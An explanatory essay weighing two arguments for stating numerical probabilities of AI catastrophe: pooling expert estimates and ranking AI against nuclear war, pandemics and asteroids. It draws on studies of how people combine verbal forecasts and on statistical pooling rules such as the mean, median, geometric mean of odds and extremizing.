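# Pooling Expert Judgments and Ranking AI Against Other Catastrophic Risks: Two Arguments for Numerical Probabilities

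## Two arguments for putting a number on AI catastrophe

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of the future away from people. Many of them call the danger "serious" or "real", while sceptics call it "remote" or "negligible". Others give a percentage, known in the field as a p(doom), after the mathematical notation for probability. For instance, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of ruining humanity's future within a hundred years, according to *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, a profile of him (Lofthouse, 2020).

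These percentages are controversial. Nobody has ever observed an AI catastrophe, and critics think that putting a number on a guess makes it look more reliable than it is. Defenders have several replies, two of which concern how a third party, such as a minister or a foundation with money to spend, can use the numbers. One is that the minister can pool many experts' numbers into a single estimate. The other is that she can compare the numbers for AI, nuclear war and pandemics to see which is largest. Defenders think she can do neither if the experts only say "serious risk".

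### What counts as doom

The "doom" in p(doom) has no official definition, and people who quote these figures often don't say which of three outcomes they mean.

A catastrophe is an event that kills a great many people quickly; a common threshold is 10% of humanity within a few years. Some writers use a different threshold or none, and a review article, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the wider term "global catastrophic risk" lacks a single precise definition. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some studies also count a fall of the population below a few thousand. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, Ord's examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. An existential catastrophe caused by AI would include a world in which machines hold power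 permanently but leave people alive.

The three outcomes overlap. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe. But a plague that killed a third of humanity, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, and a permanent machine government that killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe but not a catastrophe. A person can therefore consistently think that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. A reader who sees only the 10% and takes it to be the chance that everyone dies more than triples that person's estimate of extinction.

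Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) also point out in *Existential Risk Assessment* that one can define the broadest term, "existential catastrophe", in normative or non-normative ways. While it is a matter of fact whether everybody is dead, people's judgments of whether a surviving civilisation has lost its potential depend partly on what they think that potential was.

### Probability without a track record

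For some events, we can treat probability as a frequency. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of a given size have struck the Earth and calculate a yearly rate. Statisticians call this the frequentist notion of probability, and it is of little use for AI catastrophe. As Seth Baum writes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so we cannot calculate their probability from past events.

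That leaves the Bayesian notion, on which a probability is a degree of belief. An expert who puts an AI catastrophe at 10% is as confident that it will happen as she would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Her figure is a judgment, not a measurement of something in the world. Ord asks for a little more than a personal hunch. In *The Precipice*, he defines the probability of an existential catastrophe as the confidence humanity ought to have that it will happen, given the best evidence available.

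A degree of belief is subjective, but it is not free of rules. Suppose the expert starts at 5% and then learns something that she thinks three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. Bayes' theorem fixes her new figure:

(3 × 0.05) ÷ (3 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 14%.

Anyone who disagrees can now say whether they dispute the 5% or the "three times". An expert who started from "a real risk" would have no number to put into the formula.

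The rules do not force people to agree, however. Someone who started at 0.1% and accepted the same evidence at the same strength would arrive at 0.3%. In their survey of the field, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explain that the starting point matters more for existential risk than elsewhere in science, where enough evidence usually accumulates to make it nearly irrelevant. They also found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. So a p(doom) is always a degree of belief, and experts' figures may differ partly because they started from different probabilities.

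### The case, premise by premise

The two arguments share most of their parts, and written out together they look like this:

1. Nobody can pool verbal assessments of a risk across experts.
2. Nobody can compare verbal assessments across hazards.
3. With numerical probabilities, people can do both.
4. Pooled estimates and rankings of hazards improve decisions.

Therefore experts who warn about an AI catastrophe (or who dismiss the warnings) should state a probability.

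The argument from pooling needs premises 1, 3 and 4, and the argument from comparison needs 2, 3 and 4. The list is a reconstruction, and different people defend different premises.

Ord's examples support premise 1. He writes that some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one chance in four and others take it to mean one in 50, so putting a careful assessment into words loses much of the work that went into it. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post by a critic of his numbers, repeats another of his examples: "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. How much people actually differ over such phrases is an empirical question. Ord adds that the meaning of these phrases shifts with the stakes, since "highly unlikely" tends to suggest that a risk can be set aside, which is bad advice when the risk is the end of civilisation.

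Those complaints are about communication, and premise 1 needs the further claim that phrases with no fixed size cannot be averaged. Even then, it is a bit strong to say that nobody can pool them. One can count how many experts chose each phrase or, if they all chose from the same ordered list, find the median choice. Organisations can also fix the meanings in advance. Beard and colleagues single out the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for praise because it uses one set of terms, such as "likely", for probability and a separate set for confidence in a finding. But a term with an agreed numerical range is already partly numerical. Premise 1 is most convincing about ordinary, undefined words.

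Experts can describe very different probabilities in the same words. Three experts might each say that AI poses "a real risk" of catastrophe, but answer 1%, 5% and 40% when asked for percentages.

The reader now sees that the experts did not agree, since the highest answer is forty times the lowest. She can ask the expert at 40% what the expert at 1% has overlooked, and the other way round. She can also pool the answers, but she has to choose a rule. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by their number, is 46 ÷ 3, or about 15%. Neither is a mistake, but they respond to different changes. If the most worried expert moves from 40% to 90%, the median stays at 5% while the mean rises to 32%. If the least worried expert moves from 1% to one in a million, neither figure changes much, although that expert has gone from mild concern to something close to dismissal.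 Statisticians have devised other pooling rules partly because of cases like this, and when answers are spread as widely as they are among AI experts, the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts.

Numbers also let her compare hazards. If the three experts had also called an asteroid strike "a real risk", she could not have ranked it against AI. If their median probability for the asteroid were one in a million, then by their estimates AI would be 50,000 times as likely to cause the catastrophe. (The figures are invented, but people do use "a real risk" for both.) This argument combines premise 2 with the part of premise 3 that concerns comparison. Ord, again the plainest advocate, holds that one cannot reason clearly about the relative sizes of risks without numbers.

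Pooled estimates are available, but Beard and colleagues are more guarded about their quality than the premise suggests. They set out the usual rationale, the "wisdom of crowds", in which errors cancel and the group's median tends towards the truth as the group grows, provided that each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and people judge independently. Both conditions are doubtful for AI risk. Researchers often fill in these surveys at conferences, among colleagues who read the same things, and adding people does not remove a bias the whole group shares. Beard and colleagues rate plain surveys of opinion, the dominant method for AI, as medium for rigour and low for both handling uncertainty and usefulness.

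They also warn that people can make mistakes when doing arithmetic on pooled figures. Suppose three experts each estimate how likely it is that somebody builds superintelligent AI, and how likely extinction is if somebody does. Multiplying an expert's two answers gives that expert's overall probability of extinction from superintelligence.

| | Superintelligence is built | Extinction, if it is | Extinction from superintelligence |
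|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Expert B | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Expert C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 5%, but the median of the experts' overall probabilities is 9%. The figures differ even though no expert has made an error, because the medians of a group's answers need not be consistent with each other in the way that one person's beliefs should be. A reader who builds an estimate out of published medians may therefore get a figure that does not match the group's own.

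### Do the numbers improve decisions?

Premise 4 is that people are better off for using percentages in these ways. Beard and colleagues state this most firmly. They argue that people who work on existential risk need quantification both to rank research and mitigation efforts and to weigh one risk against another when a technology lowers the first and raises the second.

The economist Ezra Karger makes a more modest case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, their own and other people's, without stating them, though he does not think forecasting is the only approach to such problems. A legislator who votes for money to guard against engineered pathogens and none to guard against AI acts as if she knows something about their relative importance. Writing down a percentage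 would at least let others argue with her judgment.

*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) collects every estimate of existential risk that Michael Aird could find. He judged that such figures are probably better, and perhaps very much better, than nothing or than phrases like "plausible", because people with few estimates have less to go on when they decide which risks to worry about most. But his own experience also shows how the premise could fail. The figures that many of his readers had seen came from one informal survey of researchers in 2008, which by one account had 13 participants. Aird believes that those figures contributed to his own change of career. He regards this as a problem, and hoped that a larger collection would reduce the influence of any single source. Numbers do influence decisions, but whether they improve them depends on how good the numbers are.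 Aird lists many reasons for doubt, including that most people who make such estimates are already worried about the subject.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, agree that governments must prioritise, and point out that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) they argue that the available probabilities do not help, because they are speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The blogger who criticises Ord similarly complains that a hard number conveys a certainty its author lacks. That seems too sweeping as a general rule, because a degree of belief of 10% is itself a statement of uncertainty, and Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The complaint is more plausible as a prediction about how readers will treat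 the number once it is repeated without its caveats.

### One scale, several questions

Another objection is that experts may be answering different questions. This would hold even if every expert were honest, well informed and properly humble. Two people can each give a percentage while one is thinking of extinction and the other of any collapse of civilisation. Averaging or ranking their figures then gives a result that looks exact but doesn't refer to any one outcome.

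Ord's estimate has already been compared with one that measures something different. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation collapses at 1 in 2, which makes him look three times as pessimistic. When Lofthouse raised the comparison, Ord replied, "We're estimating different things," because Rees was counting collapses from which people might recover. He added that Rees would probably put the chance of extinction below 1 in 6. That comparison is also slightly inexact, since Ord's 1 in 6 covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

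The three experts could be in the same position. Perhaps the one who answered 1% meant extinction, the one who answered 5% meant an existential catastrophe, and the one who answered 40% meant any event that kills a tenth of humanity. Their median is still 5%, but they may not disagree about anything, and 5% is one expert's answer to one of three questions. The phrase "a real risk" would have hidden this too, but nobody would have tried to average it. Aird, who wants more numbers, saw a similar problem in his own collection. When a reader asked for forecasts in a more consistent format, he replied that many of the predictions were unclear about what they predicted, and that he might try to fix that first.

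## What happens when people combine words such as "likely"

Taken literally, premise 1 is false, because people pool verbal assessments all the time. A patient whose two surgeons both call an operation "likely" to succeed forms one overall impression of her chances. For the argument, it matters whether that impression is accurate and whether another patient who heard the same surgeons would form the same one. Psychologists have studied this with forecasts about share prices, tennis and baseball. None of the experiments below involved AI or other catastrophic risks, so applying their results to a minister who listens to AI experts is an extrapolation.

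### Averaging and counting

Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, report eight studies with 7,334 participants. In one study, participants read forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who agreed with each other, of how likely a share was to rise over the next year. Some participants read two numerical forecasts, while others read two verbal forecasts of "rather likely". Participants then gave their own forecast on a ten-point scale from "nearly impossible" to "nearly certain", on which "rather likely" was point 7.

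According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Gaertig works, more than 29% of the people who read the words chose 8, 9 or 10, which made them more confident than either adviser. Almost 90% of the people who read numbers did not go beyond what the advisers said. Mislavsky and Gaertig call it "counting" when someone ends up closer to certainty than any of the advisers, as if each "likely" added to the last, whereas someone who averages ends up near the typical adviser.

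People counted in both directions, so two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved some of them towards "quite unlikely". They also counted when they saw the forecasts one after the other, had more than two advisers, judged real baseball games, or had money at stake on a football result. The researchers tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them. Participants probably did not think that a second verbal forecast contained more new information than a second numerical one.

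The paper's full title ends "60% and 60% Is 60%, but Likely and Likely Is Very Likely", which overstates the share-price result. Using words instead of numbers raised the share of readers who gave an estimate more extreme than any forecast they read from a little over one in ten to nearly three in ten. That is still a problem for anyone who takes advice in words. If a minister asks several experts about AI catastrophe and each says "unlikely", she may conclude that it is "very unlikely", which none of them believes.

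### Phrases that point up and phrases that point down

"Rather likely" conveys a higher probability than "rather unlikely". It also draws attention to the event happening, whereas "rather unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. Psychologists call this focus the directionality of a phrase. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) separated probability from directionality by adding "a chance", which conveys a low probability but draws attention to the event happening, and "not completely certain", which conveys a higher probability but draws attention to the event not happening.

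The researchers recruited 597 people in the United Kingdom and Ireland for their first experiment. Each participant read one analyst's forecast that a share would rise, rated the likelihood from 1 to 10, then read an identical forecast from a second analyst and rated it again. They also asked what probability each phrase conveys on its own.

| Forecast from both analysts | Average meaning of the phrase | Rating after one analyst | Rating after both |
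|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 68% | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| "A chance" | 42% | 5.91 | 6.77 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | 5.49 | 4.97 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | 4.15 | 3.49 |
| 60–70% | | 6.71 | 7.21 |
| 30–40% | | 4.77 | 5.32 |

Ratings moved according to whether a phrase was positive or negative, not according to the probability it conveyed. When two analysts said there was "a chance" of the rise, ratings of its likelihood went up, even though the phrase conveys less than 50%. Ratings went down for "not completely certain", which conveys a higher probability. If repetition simply pushed people away from the middle, "a chance" should have lowered the ratings.

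Teigen and colleagues think listeners hear these phrases partly as advice. Earlier research found that people encourage a patient to try a cure described as "possible" and discourage her from one whose benefit is "uncertain", even if the two words convey the same probability. Two advisers who both use positive phrases then seem to support the same advice.

This matters for AI because the usual phrases emphasize either the chance of catastrophe, as "a real risk" does, or the chance of avoiding it, as "unlikely" and "remote" do. Two experts who both put the probability at 20% could reasonably choose different phrases. A listener who hears several experts say "a real risk" could end up with an estimate well above 20%, while one who hears several say "unlikely" could end up below it.

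The effect also occurred with numbers, as the last two rows of the table show. A second forecast of 30–40% raised the average rating by about half a point, although the second analyst added nothing new. Mislavsky and Gaertig labelled every point of their scale, so a participant who read "60% to 69%" twice could tick a box with exactly that label. Teigen and colleagues suspect that this made averaging look more natural than it is. They conclude that two "likelys" usually make an event seem only a bit more likely than one does, and that numbers work much like positive phrases. The largest difference they found was between numbers and negative phrases.

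The team's third experiment, with 920 people in the United Kingdom, is closer to the minister's situation because experts on AI rarely use identical words. Some participants judged single forecasts, and others judged a pair of differing forecasts about the same share. For "a chance" and "rather likely", the average of the single judgments was 50%, but people who saw both said 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the average was 40%, and people who saw both said 33%. For 30–40% and 60–70%, the average was 48%, and people who saw both said 50%. These shifts are modest, and a minister could accept most of them.

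In the same experiment, the researchers also asked participants whether the two analysts agreed, and the answers seem more worrying for verbal advice. People tended to think that analysts who said "a chance" and "rather likely" agreed, and that analysts who said 30–40% and 60–70% disagreed. The phrases were also somewhat closer together (about 19 points apart in participants' own estimates, against 26 for the numbers), so the wording may not explain all of the difference. But the result suggests that a minister who hears three experts say "a real risk" may not notice any disagreement between them.

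### When counting is right

So far counting has looked like a mistake, but often it isn't one. Suppose a bettor knows nothing about a tennis doubles team and puts its chance of winning at 50%. A scout who has watched one of the two players tells him 70%. It is easiest to follow the next step in odds, meaning the probability that the team wins divided by the probability that it loses. The scout has moved the bettor's odds from 1 to 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.33. A second scout has watched only the other player, and she also says 70%. Her evidence is separate, so it should multiply the odds by 2.33 again:

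2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.4, which is a probability of about 84%.

Averaging the forecasts would leave the bettor at 70%, which is too cautious because neither scout knew what the other had seen. But if both scouts had watched both players, he would learn little from the second forecast except that the first scout had not misread the evidence. He should then stay near 70%, and counting would make him overconfident.

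The right way to combine two probabilities also depends on where the experts started. Suppose two experts each put an AI catastrophe at 10%, having started from the same probability and then seen entirely separate evidence. If they both started at 1%, each found evidence that multiplied the odds by 11, and combining the evidence gives about 55%. If they both started at 50%, each found evidence against catastrophe, and the combined figure is about 1%. The average is 10% in both cases, so averaging exact numbers is not always correct either. Real experts on AI share much of their evidence, so neither extreme is realistic. Statisticians who pool forecasts sometimes push the result further from 50% to allow for separate evidence, a correction called extremizing.

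Most earlier research had found that people don't notice whether their advisers are independent. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, wondered whether this was because researchers had nearly always used numerical forecasts, which might prompt people to average out of habit. They invented a company retreat where organisers paired tennis players at random, so partners' skills were unrelated. In some matches both scouts had watched both players, and in others each scout had watched a different one. The 241 participants in the first study rated the team's chances on a nine-point scale after one scout's forecast and again after an identical forecast from the other.

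On average, participants moved 0.38 of a point towards the nearer end of the scale when the scouts had watched different players, and 0.22 when they had watched the same ones. They moved 0.45 of a point with verbal forecasts and 0.15 with numerical ones. So people adjusted for independence, and those who read numbers did so about as much as those who read words. Participants moved further with verbal forecasts whether or not the scouts had watched the same players. The averages were similar in a second study, with 238 participants and scouts whose forecasts differed by one step. Participants moved 0.36 of a point when the scouts' evidence was independent and 0.22 when it was shared, and 0.39 with verbal forecasts and 0.19 with numerical ones.

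The result is encouraging, with two reservations. First, Strueder and Windschitl made independence unusually easy to see, which they think explains why their participants did better than people in earlier research. A minister who hears that five researchers are worried about AI rarely learns how much of their evidence they share. Second, participants were less sensitive to independence when the forecasts were below the midpoint of the scale. For those forecasts, the second study found no reliable effect of independence, and the first found an effect on how many people moved but not on how far they moved on average. This matters because most experts' estimates of AI catastrophe are below 50%.

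### Arithmetic with words

Some uses of expert judgment require arithmetic, such as averaging several assessments or multiplying the chances of two steps that both have to happen. Listeners who form an overall impression from words such as "likely" are not doing this arithmetic.

In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) asked people to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Across four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, people were more accurate and more consistent with exact numbers such as .75 than with words such as "likely". This was true of both intelligence analysts and people without that expertise, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for calculator use. Part of the reason was that people given numbers tended to calculate the answer, while people given words tended to guess.

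In the fourth experiment, participants who received ranges such as ".70 to .80" did no better than those who received words. This is a problem for the idea of attaching a range to each word so that words can be pooled.

People don't always average numerical forecasts either. In another experiment, Teigen and colleagues showed 477 people forecasts from two analysts, one who said 30–40% and one who said 60–70%. After reading both, participants who saw the lower forecast first gave the share 6.1 out of 10, while those who saw the higher one first gave it 4.7. The researchers had not expected this, and one of their explanations is that some participants misunderstood the task and rated only the second analyst. People can avoid this order effect by averaging the midpoints, 35% and 65%, which gives 50% in either order. To average "a chance" and "rather likely", they would first have to decide what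 the phrases mean.

### Scales that fix the meaning of words

Some organisations decide in advance what range each term covers. NATO's doctrine for intelligence analysts has five terms. "Likely" means 60% to 90%, "even chance" means 40% to 60%, "unlikely" means 10% to 40%, and there is one more term at each end. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for 66% or more and "very likely" for 90% or more. A forecast of 62% is therefore "likely" at NATO but not in an IPCC report.

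A scale helps only if readers apply it. Researchers tested NATO's scale on 1,236 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the scale and then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, half of whom might survive or die. Some saw the probability given only as "likely" or "unlikely", others saw the word with its range beside it, and others saw only the range. The researchers then asked participants what probability the analyst had in mind.

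Among people who had seen the complete scale, about 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69% of those who read the word and the range together and of those who read the range alone. The median estimate from people who read only words was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many of them probably meant "don't know", since 37% answered within a point of 50%, compared with 9% and 6% in the other two groups. When the researchers left out the people who answered near 50%, estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" did differ, but people who had read only words still agreed less with the scale.

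Participants could also reopen the scale just before they answered, and slightly more than half did. This helped those who had read only words, but they still did worse than people who saw the range in the sentence itself. Some of the errors are probably carelessness by people filling in an online survey, which no scale can fix. For example, around 19% of participants gave a best estimate that was below their own lowest estimate or above their own highest.

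*Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes a similar experiment with the scale that American intelligence agencies use. Its 924 participants saw the official ranges in one of several formats, or not at all. Average agreement between readers' interpretations and the scale was 66% when the range appeared in brackets in the text, and 32% when readers had no guidance. Other formats, such as a note that popped up when readers moved the mouse over the word, made no substantial difference. Psychologists who tested the climate panel's scale, eventually in 24 countries and 17 languages, also found that readers understood the terms better with the range printed beside each word than with free access to the table.

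Attaching a numerical range to a word such as "likely" helps to the extent that it gives the reader numbers. In the NATO experiment, the word added nothing measurable once the range was there, and it might even do some harm. Dhami and Mandel (2022) point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that a word remains imprecise even with a range attached. Words also have a direction, which lets speakers save face and quietly influence what listeners think and do.

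Even a reader who applied the NATO scale perfectly would get only wide ranges from combining its terms. Suppose one expert says "likely" and another says "unlikely". Their average could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, which covers all of "even chance" and parts of "unlikely" and "likely". If an expert says it is "likely" that somebody builds a dangerous system, and "likely" that such a system, if built, causes a catastrophe, the product could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

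For catastrophic risks, the bottom of the scale is the bigger problem. NATO has one term for everything under 10%, so the experts who believe 1% and 5% would both have to use it, as would an astronomer who puts the chance of an asteroid catastrophe at one in a million. That is reasonable for military analysts forecasting the next month, but it works poorly for comparing rare disasters. A finer scale could have a separate term for each factor of ten, but the words would then add nothing to the numerical ranges that define them.

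Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. People can pool verbal assessments, but only after someone has turned each word into a range or a place in a ranked list. When experts leave that conversion to their listeners, different listeners convert the same word differently. Listeners are also swayed by whether a phrase stresses that the event may happen or that it may not, and sometimes by repetition. Only the expert knows what she meant, and she does the conversion herself when she states a percentage.

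## Rules for pooling numerical probabilities

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and a minister wants a single figure. Three ordinary ways of averaging these answers give different results. The arithmetic mean is 13.2%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 3.5%.

Real answers can be even more spread out. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After an analyst converted their answers to yearly risks and left out the zeros, the arithmetic mean was about 22 times the average on the odds scale.

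### The mean and the median

Statisticians call the arithmetic mean the linear pool. Its general form is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With equal weights it is the everyday average.

Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, explain that using the rule is like drawing one of the five experts at random and adopting her forecast. That makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which, but less sense if each expert knows part of the truth about the same thing, as is usual in geology and probably in AI.

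As with the three experts earlier, the mean depends heavily on the highest answer. The expert at 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, and without her the mean is 4%.

The median (the average of the middle two answers if the number of answers is even) hardly responds to one extreme answer. That suits surveys in which some people answer carelessly, but it also ignores how worried the most worried experts are. As the earlier table of superintelligence estimates showed, multiplying the medians of several steps doesn't give the median of the whole.

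### The geometric mean of odds

Here the minister converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O ÷ (1 + O).

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 0.000000059, and the fifth root of that is 0.0358, which converts to a probability of 0.0358 ÷ 1.0358, or about 3.5%. She would get the same answer by averaging the logarithms of the odds. For a yes-or-no event, this method is the logarithmic pool with equal weights.

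The rationale for averaging log odds comes from Bayes' theorem, in which evidence multiplies the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average roughly reflects how much evidence the experts think there is, on average. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as big as the step from 1% to 10%, while on the probability scale the second step is ten times as big.

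Which scale is better depends partly on what the minister wants from a forecast. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects the pooling rules to the scores used to reward forecasters. The linear pool matches the squared score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. The logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who pays experts by one of these scores, and is paid by the same score herself, gets the highest guaranteed profit by using the matching pool.

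Under the logarithmic score, 1% and 0.1% are quite different forecasts, while under the squared score they are nearly the same. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so by that measure a move from 0.1% to 1% matters exactly as much as a move from 50% to 50.9%, though the first may seem more important to a reader who cares about rare disasters.

### Updating before or after pooling

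Suppose all five experts read the same new result and agree that it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. The minister could pool their old figures and then update the pooled figure, or she could let each expert update and then pool the new figures. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same answer.

The geometric mean of odds passes this test. Everyone's odds triple, so their geometric mean triples too, and the pooled estimate rises from 3.5% to 9.7% whether the update comes before or after pooling.

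The arithmetic mean fails because the same five experts and the same evidence give different results depending on whether pooling or updating comes first. If the minister pools first, the evidence raises the pooled probability from 13.2% to 31.4%. If the experts update first, their probabilities become 0.3%, 2.9%, 13.6%, 25% and 75%, and the mean of these is 23.4%.

The gap arises because the result was about twice as probable on the views of the expert at 50% as on those of the expert at 0.1%. When the minister updates the mean, she in effect gives the worried expert nearly twice the other's weight for having thought the result more likely. When the experts update first, she weights them equally. She could make the two orders agree by adjusting the weights after each piece of evidence, but people who average survey answers rarely do that.

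Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is the classic survey of pooling rules. Allard and colleagues credit them with showing that, among rules that meet certain structural conditions, only logarithmic pools with weights that sum to 1 are externally Bayesian, meaning that updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. The median doesn't meet those conditions, but it is also externally Bayesian for a yes-or-no event with an odd number of experts, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number doesn't change who is in the middle.

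The geometric mean of odds has a defect that matters for comparing hazards, though this argument for it looks strong. Suppose one expert gives AI a 1% chance and nuclear war a 10% chance of being the first cause of a catastrophe, and another gives AI 10% and nuclear war 1%. Both put the total at 11%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% for each hazard, or 6.5% together, but pooling the totals gives 11%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5% for each hazard, which adds up to 11%. Statisticians call this property marginalization: pooling the parts and then adding them gives the same result as pooling the totals. According to Allard and colleagues, only linear pooling has it. A minister who wants a table whose rows add up therefore has a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean.

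| Rule | Keeps the figure when all experts agree | Same answer whether experts update before or after pooling | Hazards add up to the pooled total | One zero makes the pool zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Median | Yes | Yes, for one yes-or-no event and an odd number of experts | No | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% | No, unless they all say 50% | No | No | Yes |

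### What one zero does

Now suppose the most relaxed expert lowers her answer while the other four stay where they are.

| Lowest answer | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| One in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Exactly 0 | 13.2% | 5% | 0 |

If one expert answers 0%, the product of the odds is zero, so that expert overrides the other four. An answer of 100% instead makes the pooled probability 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the formula is undefined.

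In the 2022 tournament, 7 of 163 estimates of extinction from AI were exactly zero. Most people who write zero probably mean "too small to bother with", since no evidence could change the mind of someone who really assigned zero. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. That works, but the pooled estimate then depends heavily on the limit. It is 3.5% if the minister replaces the zero with 0.1%, and 5.4% if she replaces it with 1%.

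### Extremizing

A pooled estimate may be too cautious if each expert has only part of the evidence, as with the two tennis scouts who had each watched a different player. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, correct for this with

t(p) = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

The formula multiplies the log odds by a, which moves the estimate away from 50% when a is greater than 1. With an illustrative value of a = 2.5, the five experts' mean falls from 13.2% to 0.9%.

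One of their two reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by up to 99, so errors drag the mean towards the middle. This has little effect on the median, so the researchers were puzzled when extremizing improved the median too. They concluded that forecasters who suspect they are missing information sensibly give less extreme answers than their own evidence suggests. If everyone does so and they are all missing different things, the group knows more than its average answer implies. If forecasters shrink their log odds to a fraction c of what the full evidence supports, the right correction is a = 1 ÷ c.

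The same researchers later found cases where the best value of a was less than 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. So the correction can go in either direction. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, tie the amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked what an aggregator can guarantee without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. In general, she can guarantee nothing. Suppose two people each see a different coin toss, and an event happens exactly when the coins differ. Each honestly says 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those two numbers, although together the two people know it for certain.

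They therefore assumed that each extra expert adds less than the one before. With five experts, following one chosen at random then guarantees at least 20% of the improvement over the prior that a person with all the evidence would achieve. Averaging guarantees about 34%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees about 41%. The extremizing factor approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. If all the experts have seen the same evidence, however, it is best not to extremize.

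Their method also moves the estimate away from the prior, the probability before any expert's private evidence, and not away from 50%. For AI this difference is enormous. Jaime Sevilla, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, adapts the idea to odds:

pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b),

where b is the log odds of the prior and d is the factor. The five experts' average on the odds scale was 3.5%. With d = 1.73 and a prior of 50%, it falls to 0.3%. With a prior of 1%, the experts' evidence counts as alarming, and the estimate rises to 8.3%.

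As with the two experts who both said 10%, the right correction depends on the experts' prior. If everyone shares the new evidence and the aggregator updates that prior along with the forecasts, this version also becomes externally Bayesian.

### Weighting by track record

All of these rules, including the median, can give some experts more weight than others. The obvious basis for the weights is each expert's record of being right. In the best-known procedure, devised by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions in their field, giving ranges rather than single figures. The analyst knows the true answers and the experts don't. She scores each expert on whether the true answers fall inside the ranges as often as they should and on how narrow the ranges are. She multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight in a linear pool, and gives no weight to anyone whose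 ranges are too unreliable.

An aggregator can also learn weights over time. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if she adjusts the weights after every outcome, using the pool that matches her scoring rule, she eventually scores almost as well per question as if she had known the best fixed weights from the beginning. But this requires a long series of outcomes.

There is no such series for an AI catastrophe, so the analyst would have to score people on something else and hope that the skill transfers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives some evidence on this. It scores the forecasts that 169 domain experts and superforecasters made in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, using the 38 of 172 questions that have known outcomes. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were all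 close to zero, so people who did well were not systematically more or less worried than people who did badly.

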